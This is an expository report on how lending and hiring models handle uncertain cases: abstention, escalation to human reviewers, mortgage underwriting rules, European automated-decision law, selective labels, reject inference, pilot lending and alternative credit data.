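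O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, object to confidence thresholds altogether. A model has less data on small groups, so it tends to be less confident about them and abstains on them most. Minorities are more often in small groups. O'Neill and Costello propose abstaining only when the data rule out every fixed prediction.

The method sorts people into groups that match on every recorded field and requires the same answer for everyone in a group. A statistical test then checks whether "yes for all" or "no for all" is compatible with the outcomes so far. In a group of 100 where 51 had the outcome, the test rules out both answers, so the model abstains. In a group of 6 where 3 had it, the sample is too small to rule out either answer, so the model makes a prediction instead of abstaining. It chooses the answer that best fits the larger groups these people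 belong to, such as everyone of the same age and occupation.

The method abstained on 50.4 percent of people in the Adult census data, 9.6 percent in COMPAS and 11.3 percent in Bank Marketing, a dataset about who takes up a bank's offer. When it made a prediction in COMPAS, it was right 77.6 percent of the time, compared with 67 to 69 percent for three other models. This comparison probably overstates its advantage, because O'Neill and Costello gave their method the whole dataset and tested it on the same people, while the other models trained on 80 percent of the data. The 5,388 people in COMPAS fall into 1,485 groups, and for a group of one or two, the method can largely repeat the outcomes it was given. O'Neill and Costello argue that their approach cannot overfit in the usual sense, but they leave a test on new people to future work.

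Their rule also suits some decisions better than others. The lender described earlier had 1,200 defaults among 10,000 loans to one group of customers and 3 among 25 to another. If the customers within each group matched on every field, the rule would abstain on the first group, because neither "all repay" nor "all default" fits the data, and predict repayment for the second. But the lender knows the first group's risk better, and can base a decision on a 12 percent chance of default without assuming that everyone will repay. The rule is more useful for finding groups in which the recorded fields cannot separate the people who repay from those who don't, so that the lender can look for a field that does.

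### Unanswered cases still need a decision

A credit bureau abstains when it sends a code instead of a score, but the lender can still refuse the applicant. Whenever a model abstains, its user can treat the uncertainty as risk in this way. The lender in the earlier example did best to abstain on applicants with a default risk between 5 and 55 percent. If it refuses everyone in that band, it in effect lowers its cutoff from 10 percent to 5 and turns away people with a risk of 5 to 10 percent, on whom it expected to make money.

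Cases that a model leaves unanswered may well be riskier on average, but refusing them all turns away people who would pay. The Taiwan Credit figures imply that the decision trees made predictions for 433 of every 1,000 women and abstained on the other 567. About 11 percent of the first group defaulted, compared with about 28 percent of the second. With the payoffs used here, a lender would lose money by approving all 567. But about 410 of them paid, and the models' disagreement doesn't show which ones.

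O'Neill and Costello suggest sending cases the model declines to predict to an expert, such as a loan underwriter, or collecting more information about them. The operator has to arrange one of these options before the model goes into use and include its cost when setting the threshold for abstaining.

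## Passing the case to a human reviewer

Escalating a case is worth doing only if the reviewer outperforms the model by enough to justify the cost of the review.

### When a fallible reviewer is worth the cost

Chow's rule for abstaining compares the cost of a likely error with a fixed cost of not answering. If a reviewer takes the case, the cost of not answering includes the reviewer's own mistakes. The system should therefore escalate when

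error cost × model's chance of error > review cost + error cost × reviewer's chance of error

Suppose an error costs a lender 5, a review costs 1, and the model is right about 75 percent of cases like this one. Using the model's answer then costs 1.25 on average. Sending the case to a perfect reviewer costs 1, so the lender should do that. If the reviewer is right only 90 percent of the time, the average cost rises to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the lender should keep the model's answer, even though the reviewer is more accurate.

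At these prices, escalating a case is worthwhile only if the reviewer's accuracy is more than 20 percentage points above the model's. For a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time, that means cases where the model is right less than 70 percent of the time. The comparison depends on the reviewer's accuracy on escalated cases, which are usually harder than average. An underwriter who decides 95 percent of all applications correctly may do much worse on the escalated ones.

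### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer can improve on a model only by having information, authority or judgment that the model lacks.

In an earlier example, half of the no-score applicants had a 4 percent risk of default and half had a 20 percent risk, so a lender that breaks even at 10 percent and can't tell them apart should refuse them all. A reviewer who only rereads the application form can't tell them apart either. Suppose she asks for rent records instead, and 80 percent of the safer applicants have a clean record, compared with 30 percent of the riskier ones. If the lender approves only applicants with clean records, it lends to 40 safer and 15 riskier applicants out of every 100. On average, 4.6 of these 55 would default and the lender would earn 900, or 9 per application reviewed, so the review is worthwhile if it costs less than 9 per application.

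The reviewer has an advantage here because they have the rent record, but that advantage may disappear if the lender starts collecting rent records from everyone, since a model can then use them too.

Authority matters because a reviewer may see a mistake and be unable to correct it. An official who knows that an averaged wage is wrong can help the claimant only if the agency's rules let them set it aside. Judgment is harder to define, but it includes deciding whether an unusual document, such as a letter from a former employer, explains a gap.

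### Training the model and the routing rule together

To apply the escalation rule, a lender has to know how accurate the model and the reviewer are on each kind of case. Researchers call methods that learn this from past cases "learning to defer". Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train the model and the routing rule together, rather than training the model first and then deciding when to call a reviewer, because the model that is most accurate on its own may not be the best one to pair with a reviewer.

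In this invented example, 60 percent of applicants are employees and 40 percent are self-employed. The last column shows the result of sending each group to the automated system or the human reviewer, whichever is more accurate for that group, ignoring the cost of review.

| | Accuracy on employees | Accuracy on self-employed | Overall, alone | Overall, model and reviewer together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
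| Reviewer | 80% | 95% | 86% | |
| Model A | 85% | 85% | 85% | 89% |
| Model B | 92% | 65% | 81% | 93% |

Model A is better alone, but Model B is better with this reviewer, who handles the self-employed applicants that Model B often gets wrong.

Mozannar and Sontag add "escalate" to the model's list of possible answers. During training, the model gets credit for the correct answer, and also for "escalate" on cases the reviewer got right. The model therefore learns to predict and to choose which cases to pass on at the same time.

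*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes several later changes. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) worked on calibration, so that when the estimated chance that the reviewer is right is 80 percent, the reviewer is right about 80 percent of the time. Narasimhan and colleagues (2022) left a finished model unchanged and learned only when to escalate, which would suit a lender that buys its model from someone else. Alves and colleagues (2024) assigned cases to several experts, each with a limited workload.

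Such methods usually need past cases for which the lender has both the reviewer's decision and the correct answer. Because of selective labels, a lender's data may show that a reviewer approved some bad loans, but not how many good borrowers she turned away.

### How the FHA refers mortgages to underwriters

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures mortgages made by private lenders. Nearly all applications go through its scorecard, TOTAL, which returns only "Accept" or "Refer". According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, "Accept" means that the FHA will insure the loan without a manual review, with some exceptions, and "Refer" means that an underwriter must assess it. A lender may not deny a loan solely on TOTAL's assessment, a rule that was already in FHA guidance from 2004.

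Some accepted loans go to an underwriter as well. FHA's *Manual Underwriting of the Borrower* (2016), a set of training slides, tells lenders to downgrade an "Accept" if the file contains information that TOTAL can't evaluate, if the borrower disputes $1,000 or more of bad debts on the credit report, or if business income has fallen by more than 20 percent. In these cases the underwriter has relevant information that the scorecard lacks, so the loan needs a review even if the scorecard's result was clear.

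For a borrower without a score, the lender can order a special report or build a credit history itself. According to the slides, it needs three references, including at least one for rent, a phone or utilities. The others can include insurance premiums, school fees, childcare or a year of regular saving. The lender must confirm that each company exists and get proof of the last 12 months of payments.

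The 24-year-old who has never borrowed might qualify for a mortgage this way, using records of her rent, phone and car insurance. Someone her age who lives with his parents and shares their phone plan might have none of the required references.

Manual underwriting also has tighter terms. According to Gustan Cho's *FHA Manual Underwriting Mortgage Guidelines*, a mortgage broker's guide, borrowers without a score can generally spend at most 31 percent of their income on housing and 43 percent on all debt payments, including housing. Other strengths in the application can't raise these limits. HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2014-02* (2014) also requires savings of at least one monthly mortgage payment for manually underwritten loans on homes with one or two units.

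Individual lenders can remove this option altogether. *FHA Overlays* (2026), one lender's list of extra conditions, requires every borrower to have at least one credit score. An underwriter there has no authority to approve a borrower without a score, even if convinced by a perfect rent record.

Fewer borrowers may need the manual route in future. HUD announced in April 2026 that the FHA would permit two newer scores, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T. If these cover more people, some borrowers who now have no score will get one. However, according to the training slides, lenders must apply the ordinary credit rules to anyone with a score. A first score would help some borrowers but could hurt those with a low one.

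### Fannie Mae's two routes

Besides the 36 percent debt limit described earlier, Fannie Mae restricts manually underwritten loans for applicants without credit scores to one-unit homes. Its automated system, Desktop Underwriter, evaluates loans for homes with up to four units. If the system can assess a borrower's cash flow from bank-account data, the lender doesn't have to verify rent or utility payments. If the system doesn't approve the loan, a 12-month report on the borrower's accounts may improve the result, and some loans can still go to an underwriter.

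Fannie Mae's *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) still sets a minimum score for manually underwritten loans, 620 at a fixed rate or 640 at an adjustable rate, unless no borrower on the loan has a score. Borrowers who have frozen their credit data at two or more bureaus can't use either automated or manual underwriting. Borrowers choose these freezes, often to prevent fraud, and can usually lift them.

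The manual rules leave underwriters little room for judgment, so most of what they add is information. Fannie Mae's *Documentation and Assessment of a Nontraditional Credit History* (2024) requires 12 consecutive months of housing payments with none late, and allows only one other account to have been 30 days late in that time. A creditor's reference must state amounts, dates and the number of late payments, not just a word like "satisfactory".

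If a foreign borrower has too few US credit references, Fannie Mae requires the lender to use references from other countries. The 45-year-old immigrant's repayments abroad could then count in her favour.

### How well people use discretion

Studies of human discretion in lending have reached different conclusions. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) describes a randomised field experiment in which some lenders could use a slider to adjust the output of an AI-based credit model. These lenders got better results than those without the slider, which supports letting people adjust a model's output when they have information about a borrower that the model doesn't use.

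*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, compared algorithms with human underwriters in a randomised experiment in car lending. The algorithm's loans earned about 10 percent more profit. This result and Costello, Down and Mehta's could both be right, because people adjusted the model in that experiment but replaced it in this one.

Discretion can also affect who gets a loan. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell and colleagues studied the Paycheck Protection Program, through which the US government backed loans to small firms during the pandemic. Lenders chose which firms to serve but bore no credit risk. Online "fintech" lenders, which relied heavily on automation, made about 17 percent of all the loans but more than half of those to Black-owned firms. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms.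 Howell and colleagues attribute part of this increase to removing human bias. But automation also made small loans cheaper to process and let banks reach more places, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of bias alone.

Evidence from mortgages suggests a smaller effect. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that applicants' recorded risk factors explained most of the racial gap in refusals. The remaining gap was 1 to 2 percentage points, partly because of risk factors missing from their data.

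The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendation. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness, and seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm didn't have. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence about lenders, but bail judges work under different incentives and with different information. The study still suggests that an organisation should measure its reviewers individually, since an average would hide the few who improve on the model.

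### Withholding the prediction or adding a warning

Sargeant and colleagues object to abstention as a way of choosing cases for human review. In the systems they consider, the reviewer sees the model's prediction only when the model's confidence is high. Members of groups with less data therefore tend to go to unaided review more often. They wait longer, and their result depends more on which loan officer they get. Two equally reliable applicants could go through different processes just because one belongs to a group with less data.

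Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, this could be indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as reducing mistaken refusals. A court would ask whether the lender had a less harmful option. Sargeant and colleagues suggest correcting the model's confidence figures, setting different thresholds for different groups, or using what they call "selective friction".

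With selective friction, the reviewer sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. Everyone goes through the same process, and the reviewer keeps the information in the prediction. Sargeant and colleagues consider this easier to defend in law than abstention, but say it is uncertain whether it improves decisions. They base their argument on legal analysis and hypothetical cases, and have not tested the approach with real reviewers.

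They also discuss how selective friction could go wrong. A busy reviewer may ignore the flag and approve whatever the model recommends. More worryingly, a reviewer may refuse an applicant because of the flag, even though the model predicts she will repay. This treats uncertainty as risk, which is the mistake the flag was meant to prevent. If it happens more often to some groups, selective friction harms the people it was supposed to protect.

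A warning may also have little effect. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS risk scores in sentencing but required written warnings about the tool's limits. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have few ways to evaluate the tool and seeing the score influences them anyway.

A lender should flag predictions near its own cutoff, and those that more data could easily move across it. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when a model puts the chance of default at 0 or 100 percent and 1 when it puts it at 50 percent. A flag for entropy above 0.8 would mark applicants with a risk between about 24 and 76 percent. A lender that breaks even at 10 percent would refuse all of them anyway, while an applicant at 9 or 11 percent would get no flag.

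Whether the manual track is a disadvantage depends on what happens there. Fannie Mae's stricter terms for manual underwriting support Sargeant and colleagues' concern. But when the scorecard refers an FHA borrower to an underwriter, the borrower may prefer a slow review to a quick refusal. Selective friction also does little for the 24-year-old, because flagging a prediction doesn't supply her missing credit history, so she still needs someone who can accept her rent records.

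Sargeant and colleagues recommend that reviewers record why they agreed or disagreed with the model, to discourage them from accepting its predictions automatically. The lender should also log the model's uncertainty and whether a flag appeared. It could then check whether reviewers override flagged predictions more often for some groups, but it would need a causal evaluation to find out whether the overrides improve decisions.

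### What happens when cases pile up

The escalation rule so far has used a fixed review cost. In practice, each escalation can delay every case behind it, so the cost rises as the queue grows. Saketos and colleagues study this problem with a language model that can answer questions or pass them to human experts.

One system incurs a penalty for each wrong answer, each expert review, and each round a case waits. It should escalate a case when the expected penalty for the model's error exceeds the review penalty plus the extra future penalties from a longer queue.

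Suppose it costs 0.02 to keep a case waiting for one round, and the experts have a 50 percent chance of finishing a case in any round. If b cases are already waiting, adding another raises the expected cost of clearing the queue by

0.02 × (b + 1) / 0.5 = 0.04 × (b + 1)

The rule gives these limits for an error cost of 5, a review cost of 1 and a perfect expert. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out later arrivals.

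| Chance that the model is right | Escalate if the number already waiting is at most |
|---|---|
| 75% | 5 |
| 65% | 17 |
| 55% | 30 |

The system can escalate moderately doubtful cases when the queue is short, but when the queue is long, it should send experts only the cases where the model does little better than chance.

The system also has to estimate how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. It gets feedback only on the cases an expert reviews, which is the problem of selective labels again. If the model happens to be right in the first few cases reviewed at some confidence level, the system may stop escalating cases at that level and never get the reviews that would show the model is often wrong about them.

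Saketos and colleagues use a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy. In a run of 1,000 rounds, if experts have checked three answers at some confidence level and all were right, the method estimates accuracy at that level as about 5 percent. After 100 right answers out of 100, the estimate is about 92 percent. The system therefore escalates more cases while it has little evidence, unless the experts' queue is too long. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, taking the queue into account made a large difference when experts couldn't keep up and none when they could.

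The method assumes that experts are always right and that their review reveals the correct answer. Lending differs from these tests because loan officers make mistakes, and their decisions don't reveal whether an applicant would have repaid. A lender would have to add the cost of the officers' errors to the rule, and that cost may rise when they are hurrying through a backlog.

If the threshold for human review changes with the length of the queue, two identical applicants can also get different treatment on different days. One might go to a reviewer, while the other is left with the model's decision and might be refused a loan because too few staff were available. A lender can limit this by hiring for busy periods or by telling applicants that a decision will take longer.

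### Rights to human review in Europe

In the EU, an applicant may have a legal right to a human review even if the lender's cost calculation doesn't favour one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of an online credit application. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. For decisions that rely on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

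The EU's Court of Justice extended this protection in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract. A credit bureau therefore can't avoid Article 22 just because the lender makes the final decision. The case concerned someone who had a score, so it is less clear how the ruling applies when a bureau reports that it can't produce one. But if the lender's own software refuses the applicant automatically, that refusal can fall under Article 22.

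The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive goes further for consumer loans. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026, through national law. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even when a person also works on it, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. Someone without a credit score could then mention her rent payments, but the reviewer might not accept them as evidence.

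The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. As Sargeant and colleagues explain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits fully automated decisions that don't use especially sensitive data, provided people can get information, respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply only if the decision had no "meaningful human involvement". A lender might add a reviewer who approves almost everything and argue that the safeguards don't apply. Whether that would succeed depends on how the government and courts define "meaningful".

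The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. It requires their users to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

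## Getting the missing information

A reviewer who asks for rent records learns only about that applicant. The lender still doesn't know how people without a credit history repay as a group, and it can't find out while it refuses them all. It can lend to some of them and see whether they repay, or look for other records that predict repayment.

### Refusals that nobody can check

A lender sees outcomes only for the loans it makes, a problem known as selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes the same problem in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases him.

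*Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records of 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender that required a FICO score of at least 660. The score was missing from 23,097 applications, and none of them led to a loan. All 53,367 loans went to people with scores of 660 or above, and 8,644 of those loans defaulted. These outcomes provide no direct evidence about the people whose score was missing. If an analyst trained a model on the loans and filled in missing scores with the median, the model would treat all of those people as typical LendingClub borrowers, and there would be no loan outcomes for them to check this against.

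If a lender refuses people without a credit history because it thinks they are bad risks, next year's training data will contain none of them either. Losses show a lender when it has been too generous, but it gets no such correction when it has been too strict. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model retrains only on the cases it accepted. Every accepted case confirms the model's rule, so retraining pushes it as far as it can go in the direction it had already taken.

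*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same loop in hiring and in policing, where software learns about crime only in the neighbourhoods that police patrol. A decision can also change the outcome. If a lender charges a higher interest rate to someone who looks risky, the larger payments make default more likely.

### Reject inference

Lenders have long tried to escape the loop with "reject inference", which means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid and using those estimates to correct the model. The crudest version labels every refused applicant a defaulter. "Parceling" sorts refused applicants into score bands and labels a share of each band as defaulters, usually a larger share than among accepted people with similar scores. Reweighting gives more weight to borrowers who resemble the people the lender refused, without labeling any refused applicants.

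Whether a lender needs to correct for missing repayment outcomes depends on why they are missing. Goel and colleagues' work on past loans implies that a well-specified model of repayment needs no correction if software chose the borrowers using only recorded facts, because the outcomes are then missing at random. If loan officers also acted on things they didn't write down, the outcomes are missing not at random and the model does need correction.

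Chen and Åstebro (2005), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach for Reject Inference*, argue that most lenders' repayment data are missing not at random, because a lender using an accurate score refuses the applicants most likely to default. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, classify the data from a fully automated process as missing at random. This second reading fits the usual definition better, because the score itself explains who got a loan. Under either reading, any estimate for a group the lender has always refused is an extrapolation.

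Testing reject inference is hard because the test needs the outcomes that are missing. Chen and Åstebro used a 1993 survey of 4,589 small US firms that recorded late payments for all of them. They hid the outcomes of the riskiest-looking 38.5 percent, fitted several models, and used each one to select the same number of firms to accept. Of the firms selected by a model fitted to every outcome, 14.2 percent had been delinquent, compared with 15.4 percent for a model that ignored the hidden firms and 14.5 percent for Chen and Åstebro's own method. In a similar test on a 1998 survey, ignoring the hidden firms worked better than their method, with 12.6 percent delinquent compared with 13.1 percent.

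Kozodoi and colleagues had better data because Monedo, a lender that made very small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66 percent fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 percent of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way. The table shows what share of borrowers would fall that far behind if the lender used each method to choose the best 20 to 40 percent of applicants.

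| How the model treats refused applicants | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|
| Labels them all as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Parceling | 24.0% |
| Ignores them | 23.9% |
| Reweighting | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | 22.1% |

Assuming that every loan the lender refused would have gone bad gave the worst result of the ten methods tested, even though most loans in the random sample did go bad. Kozodoi and colleagues' method labels only the refused applicants whose predictions have the highest confidence, retrains the model, and stops when results no longer improve.

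They found that using refused applicants to evaluate a model brought a larger benefit than using them to train one. Testing on accepted borrowers alone misjudged the model's AUC by about 0.12. Giving refused applicants provisional outcomes drawn from their estimated risk cut the error to about 0.01. They calculated that better training would add about $3 of profit to an average loan of $375, while better evaluation would add about $29 by helping the lender decide how many people to accept.

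Other work is more sceptical. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of them and saw 169 defaults. It argues that these data cannot identify the quantity that reject inference is supposed to correct. It also cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that repeated retraining with such methods can raise accuracy while recall (the share of relevant cases a model finds) collapses.

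Chen and Åstebro mention that a lender can also check with a credit bureau later to see how refused applicants repaid other lenders. Blattner and Nelson did something similar for mortgages. This can't help much with people whom every lender refuses.

### What a pilot is worth

Lending to some of these people would show how often they default, but the lender could lose money on the loans. The lender in the earlier examples earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default. It estimated that 12 percent of no-score applicants would default, but if it has always refused them, that figure is a guess. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 8 or 16 percent, and that 1,000 of them will apply over the next few years.

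| | Profit if the rate is 8% | Profit if the rate is 16% | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lend to all 1,000 | 20,000 | −60,000 | −20,000 |
| Learn the rate first, then decide | 20,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Make 100 pilot loans, then decide about the 1,000 | 18,500 | −9,600 | 4,400 |

Without more information, the lender should refuse them all. If it could learn the rate in advance, it would lend only when the rate was 8 percent and would expect to gain 10,000, so it should pay no more than 10,000 for that information.

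A pilot of 100 loans to earlier applicants costs 2,000 in expectation and leaves some uncertainty about the default rate. The lender does best to lend to the next 1,000 people only if 10 or fewer of the 100 default. With exactly 10 defaults, there is a 78 percent chance that the true rate is 8 percent, just above the 75 percent needed to make lending worthwhile. Under this rule, the lender wrongly refuses the next 1,000 about 18 percent of the time if the rate is 8 percent, and wrongly accepts them about 6 percent of the time if it is 16 percent. After accounting for these mistakes and the pilot's cost, the lender expects to gain about 4,400. Doubling the pilot to 200 loans would increase the expected gain by only about 200.

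With fewer than about 310 later applicants, the pilot would cost more than the lender could expect to recover. A small credit union might therefore reasonably decline to run a pilot that a national bank should run.

A hundred loans are enough to tell a default rate of 8 percent from one of 16 percent, but telling 9 percent from 11 would take well over 1,000. Ten defaults in 100 loans are compatible with any true rate from about 5 to 18 percent. A mistake as close to the break-even rate as 9 or 11 percent costs only about 10 per loan. The lender must also choose people for the pilot at random. If loan officers pick the 100 who make the best impression, the result will make everyone else look safer than they are.

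### Why an uncertain case can deserve a bonus

Computer scientists study this kind of choice as a "bandit" problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler has to decide whether to keep playing the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) or try one he knows less about (exploration). *Profitable Bandits* (2018) applies the idea to lending, where each client provides both profit and information about similar clients.

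One common method, the upper confidence bound, ranks each option by the best result that the data still make plausible:

score = estimated quality + α × uncertainty

The number α sets how much weight the system gives to learning. In an earlier example, two groups of customers both defaulted at 12 percent, one over 10,000 loans and the other over 25. The plausible default rate is about 11.4 to 12.7 percent for the first group and 4 to 30 percent for the second. A lender that breaks even at 10 percent and uses the optimistic end of each range would refuse the first group and lend to the second.

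The bonus doesn't change the second group's estimated risk, which is still 12 percent. It reflects what the lender could gain later if the group's actual risk turns out to be lower. If the risk turns out to be higher, the bonus shrinks as the lender's estimate becomes more certain, and lending stops. A penalty for uncertainty doesn't correct itself this way, because it prevents the loans that would show whether the penalty was justified.

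Some businesses already do this. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) describes an app store that starts new advertisers with a high quality estimate so that they can win some auctions. Eighty percent of the advertisers who arrived in the first week of the data had their ads shown at least 100 times in the next six months.

A lender doesn't always benefit from exploration. In the simulations in *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022), a "greedy" lender that always followed its current estimates failed to learn when it chose from a fixed pool of applicants. When new applicants kept arriving, it did better than the exploring lenders because the applicants were varied enough for it to learn anyway. But that variety can't help a lender that refuses everyone with a missing score, because it never learns whether those applicants would have repaid.

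### Exploration in hiring

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested the idea on 88,666 applications for consulting, finance and data jobs at a large US company. Recruiters there reject 95 percent of applicants after reading their résumés, and about nine in ten interviews end without a hire.

Li and colleagues built two models from the 2016 and 2017 applications. The standard model picked the people most likely to be hired if interviewed. The other added a bonus for people whose backgrounds were unusual in the training data. Both then chose interviewees from the 39,947 applications that arrived between January 2018 and April 2019, and were retrained after every 100 applicants.

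| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Model with a bonus | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

The model with the bonus more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees compared with the recruiters' choices, although it wasn't designed to increase diversity. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from its data, the share fell to 14 percent, which was still above the recruiters' share. The second result matters for lenders because they can't use race.

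The hiring rates are estimates because this was not a live trial. Many of the people the models chose never had an interview, so Li and colleagues inferred their chances from similar applicants who did. This works if recruiters didn't spot weaknesses missing from the data, which is more plausible because they never met the applicants. Li and colleagues could also check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. People who got past strict recruiters did no better in interviews than people who got past lenient ones.

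The study is better evidence that the losses from exploration can be acceptable than that exploration improves results. The standard model had the higher estimated hiring rate, and neither model showed signs of learning during the 16 months. A model could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed. If it selected 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed 5 of them, it got 5 outcomes. Li and colleagues found an advantage from learning in simulated data only. They also measured success by the company's own hiring decisions, which may be biased.

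### Who pays for the experiment

An unsuccessful loan can leave a borrower with debt, collection calls and a damaged credit record, whereas an unsuccessful interview takes up an applicant's afternoon. About 1,300 of the 1,967 people in Monedo's random sample fell at least three months behind on their payments. The lender and later applicants benefit from what the lender learns, but these borrowers bear much of the harm. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that such samples are also very expensive for the lender.

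This is a serious objection to approving people at random, but refusing everyone also harms people. In a group with a 12 percent default rate, 88 of every 100 people approved in a pilot would repay and gain a credit history.

Smaller loans reduce the harm. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) proposes limiting how often a lender approves applicants it would normally refuse and how far below the usual cutoff it goes. It also suggests starting with a very small loan or a low-limit card. If the pilot loans were a tenth of the usual size, and profits and losses shrank in proportion, 100 of them would cost the lender 200 instead of 2,000, and a borrower who defaulted would owe a tenth as much.

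A small loan is a weaker test, however, because someone may repay 50 dollars on time and still default on 5,000. Yang and colleagues show that a lender corrects its biased data more slowly this way, although under some conditions it spends less. A missed payment on a small loan can still go on a borrower's record. A limit based on credit scores doesn't work for people without a score, so the lender would need another measure, such as a minimum income.

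*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes a trial in which a Nigerian lender enrolled 46,937 new applicants and approved half of them regardless of their credit score. Their first loans were limited to between about $2.75 and $35.75, and people who repaid on time could borrow again.

### Asking for one more item

A lender can often learn enough about an applicant without lending to her first. In "active feature acquisition", a system decides case by case which missing item is worth obtaining. An item is valuable only if it could change the decision. A few more bank statements might change the decision for an applicant with an estimated risk of 10.4 percent, but not for one with a long record and an estimated risk of 23.7 percent.

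In the earlier reviewer example, half the applicants with no score had a 4 percent risk of default and the other half had a 20 percent risk. The lender can't tell the two groups apart, so without more information it would refuse them all. Suppose it can request any of the items below and approves only applicants who pass the check.

| Item | Safer people who pass | Riskier people who pass | Gain per applicant | Cost of checking | Net gain |
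|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent record | 80% | 30% | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Bank statements | 90% | 20% | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| Proof of address | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Bank statements best distinguish the two kinds of applicant, but the rent record is the better first request because it is much cheaper to check. Proof of address fills a gap in the file but does not affect any decision.

If an applicant has a clean rent record, asking for bank statements as well is worth about 17, more than the 12 it costs. If the rent record is bad, even good statements wouldn't bring the estimated risk below 10 percent, so the lender shouldn't ask for them. This assumes that the two checks are independent among people with the same risk. Asking for the rent record first, and for statements only if it is clean, yields a net gain of 10 per applicant, compared with 4.6 if the lender asks everyone for both at the start.

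The system also has to account for which items a person could have. A young man who lives with his parents has no rent record, which is different from having a bad one. If the software treats a missing record like a bad one, it will never request the bank statements that might have got him the loan.

### Cash-flow, rent and utility data

Records like these are "alternative data", meaning information not usually found in a credit bureau's files or on an application form. The Federal Reserve distinguishes financial data, such as the money going in and out of a bank account, from non-financial data, such as a person's education or online activity. It considers the financial kind more promising for responsible use.

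Alternative data could help the 24-year-old who has never borrowed, because her bank account shows her salary coming in and her rent going out. It could also help people the Federal Reserve calls "invisible primes", who have low scores and short credit histories but are unlikely to default. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) lists people without a score and 101 million US adults with subprime or near-prime scores among those most likely to gain from alternative data.

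Some banks have begun to make small loans based partly or wholly on deposits, rent and utility payments, according to the Federal Reserve. It adds that cash-flow data can help banks give some applicants a "second look". *AI Rewrites Lending for Borrowers FICO Scores Miss*, a trade press article from PYMNTS, lists Chase and PayPal among the companies that have announced plans to use such data.

Lenders' own claims need more care. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) reports that Affirm, which lends to shoppers at checkout, has a new model that approves people its old models would have declined, including some without a FICO score. This is Affirm's own account, and a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the new borrowers repay. The model learns from the order and timing of events in a credit history, so it is likely to help people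 with little credit history more than people with none.

Selective labels are also a problem in research on alternative data. In 2019, the research group FinRegLab published a paper on cash-flow data that used records from several online and community lenders, according to a speaker at the Federal Reserve's *Unleashing a Financially Inclusive Future* (2025). Researchers can use such records to measure how well bank data predict repayment among people who got loans, but not directly among those the lenders refused.

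Lenders can easily overlook the missing repayment outcomes of applicants they refuse. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of bank-statement data for small Malaysian firms, used an existing model to score firms that had been refused, found none in the low-risk category, and concluded that the refusals reflected genuine risk. But nobody knows whether those firms would have repaid, so the result shows only that the model's scores were consistent with the refusals.

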